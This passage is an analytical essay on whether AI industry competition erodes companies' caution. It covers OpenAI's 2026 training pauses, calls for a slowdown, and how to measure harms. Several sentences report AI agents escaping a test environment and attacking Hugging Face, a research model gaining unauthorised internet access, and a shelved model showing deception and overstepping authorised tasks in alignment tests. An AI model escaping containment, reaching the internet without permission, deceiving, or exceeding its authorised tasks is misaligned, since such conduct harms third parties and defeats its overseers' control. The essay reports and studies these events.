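Competition does not always override caution. OpenAI, a leading company, stopped some of its work more than once in 2026 while its rivals continued. In July, a group of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out dangerous cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

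OpenAI reported that its safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In the same period, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and that its stricter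 requirements are slowing its releases.

The table sorts OpenAI's main steps in these months by the danger that they addressed.

| Step in 2026 | Danger |
|---|---|
| August pause in training | Cyberattacks by AI agents, and models acting without authorisation |
| September pause in training and evaluation | A model reaching the internet without permission |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and going beyond authorised tasks |
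| Support for a California bill on companion chatbots | Harm to children and teenagers who use them |
| New protections for teenagers in October | Harm to young users |

OpenAI's own agents harmed an identifiable victim, Hugging Face, without another person's choice in between, so the case is close to local harm. But OpenAI said it made the pauses because of what more capable models might do next. A pause in training also does nothing for a teenager already talking to a released model, and it does little for people living near a data centre if the company uses the same computers to serve customers.

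OpenAI's steps to protect young users came after lawsuits. California's SB 1119 requires age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, formally endorsed the bill in September, after it had passed the legislature (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*), so the endorsement could have affected little except the governor's decision to sign it. Such a law also binds OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI can protect young users without giving rivals an advantage. The parents suing OpenAI regard its earlier parental controls and expert council as cosmetic.

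The pauses are good evidence that a company in a close competition will sometimes accept a delay, but they do not show how long a delay it would accept. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, only weeks after the first pause, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the planned date for the model it had shelved. The pauses also do not show that OpenAI had become more concerned about other people for their own sake. After its agents attacked another company, a further escape could have brought lawsuits and strict regulation. The threat of these consequences would raise *C*, the company's private risk, in the inequality *G* > *C* + *w* × *H*, even if *w* did not change.

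### Public support for a slower pace

On 11 September 2026, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told OpenAI's staff about a possible safety pause coordinated with rival companies. The next day, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Altman said OpenAI would adopt similar steps.

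A company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did, but not alone, would make this kind of statement, and so would one that wanted credit for caution and expected no agreement. The companies' later actions are better evidence. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Wall Street Journal article reporting that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. Anthropic was also preparing to raise about $100 billion by selling shares and had signed large contracts for more computing. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the slowdown proposal an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies seek rules that protect them from competitors.

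Global Times has its own reason to doubt the proposal, since Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. A company can want a slower pace and still buy computing power for the next decade, because it can use that power to serve customers or do safety research. But the purchase makes slowing down more expensive, since the company must pay for the computers whether or not it trains new models on them.

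Some Chinese companies have also disclosed safety information or held back their models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its latest model that includes outside tests of extreme risks. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model, and Zhipu reviewed the security of one of its models before releasing it in stages. American companies often argue that they cannot slow down because China won't, and these steps weaken the claim that Chinese developers will ignore safety. However, these steps too mainly concern extreme risks, and none required a Chinese company to let an American one get further ahead.

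### What developers say

People who have worked at AI companies provide some of the most direct evidence of what competition is like inside them. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control very powerful AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research. In late 2026, Thorbecke mentioned reports that employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely.

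These accounts show that some staff still worry about safety while their companies compete, but not whether competition has changed how much developers in general care. People who resign over safety are likely to be more worried than those who stay, who may be reluctant to criticise the company because they own shares in it. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

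Surveys avoid some of this bias, but no published survey appears to have covered whether having a rival makes developers at the leading companies more willing to endanger users or neighbours. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and about 70% thought that AI safety research should have a higher priority. Many of these respondents worked at universities, and AI Impacts did not ask them how having a rival affected their willingness to endanger others.

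A company could learn more from its own records by comparing launches that followed a rival's announcement with launches that did not. For each group, it could count how many safety concerns staff raised beforehand and how many of those led to a delay. If staff raised just as many concerns before the competitive launches but managers acted on fewer, payoffs and pressure would explain the difference better than a loss of moral concern. If staff raised fewer, they might have stopped noticing the dangers, become afraid to report them or had less time to look.

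### Missing comparisons and uneven counts

We cannot observe how OpenAI would have acted in May 2024 without Google as a rival, or how xAI would have acted in Memphis without competitors that already had better models. Comparing one company at two dates does not isolate the effect of competition either. OpenAI had close rivals both when it hurried GPT-4o and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so their presence alone cannot explain why it behaved differently. Between those dates, its models became more dangerous, its agents attacked another company, and families sued it. Competition might still have made OpenAI respond to these changes later or less strictly than it otherwise would have.

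Comparing companies has similar limits, because xAI differs from its competitors in its owner, its age and where it builds, as well as in how far behind it started. A more useful comparison would cover many data centres and test whether companies skip pollution controls more often when a competitor is about to open a data centre of similar size, after accounting for local rules and electricity supply.

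The number of known harms is also a poor measure of how much harm a company does. Lawsuits can reveal a chatbot's conversations with users who died, but users whom it persuaded to seek help have no reason to sue. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Counting deaths therefore cannot show how many ChatGPT caused or prevented, or how many more occurred because of the hurry to launch GPT-4o.

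Harm to neighbours is even harder to measure. The Southaven figures measure tons of pollution rather than illnesses, and they became widely known because the NAACP, which had experienced lawyers, sued. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing it, calls such suits "often a last resort" for communities when regulators fail to act (*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). Towns without that legal help may have turbines that pollute just as much but have not led to a lawsuit.

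The evidence covers workers even less often. In 2023, Kenyan contractors told Time that they had suffered lasting distress from reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train its models to avoid such content. They did this work before ChatGPT existed, when OpenAI was under much less pressure from Google. Counting only harms since ChatGPT's launch would leave these workers out, and could lead people to blame the race for a kind of harm that began without it.
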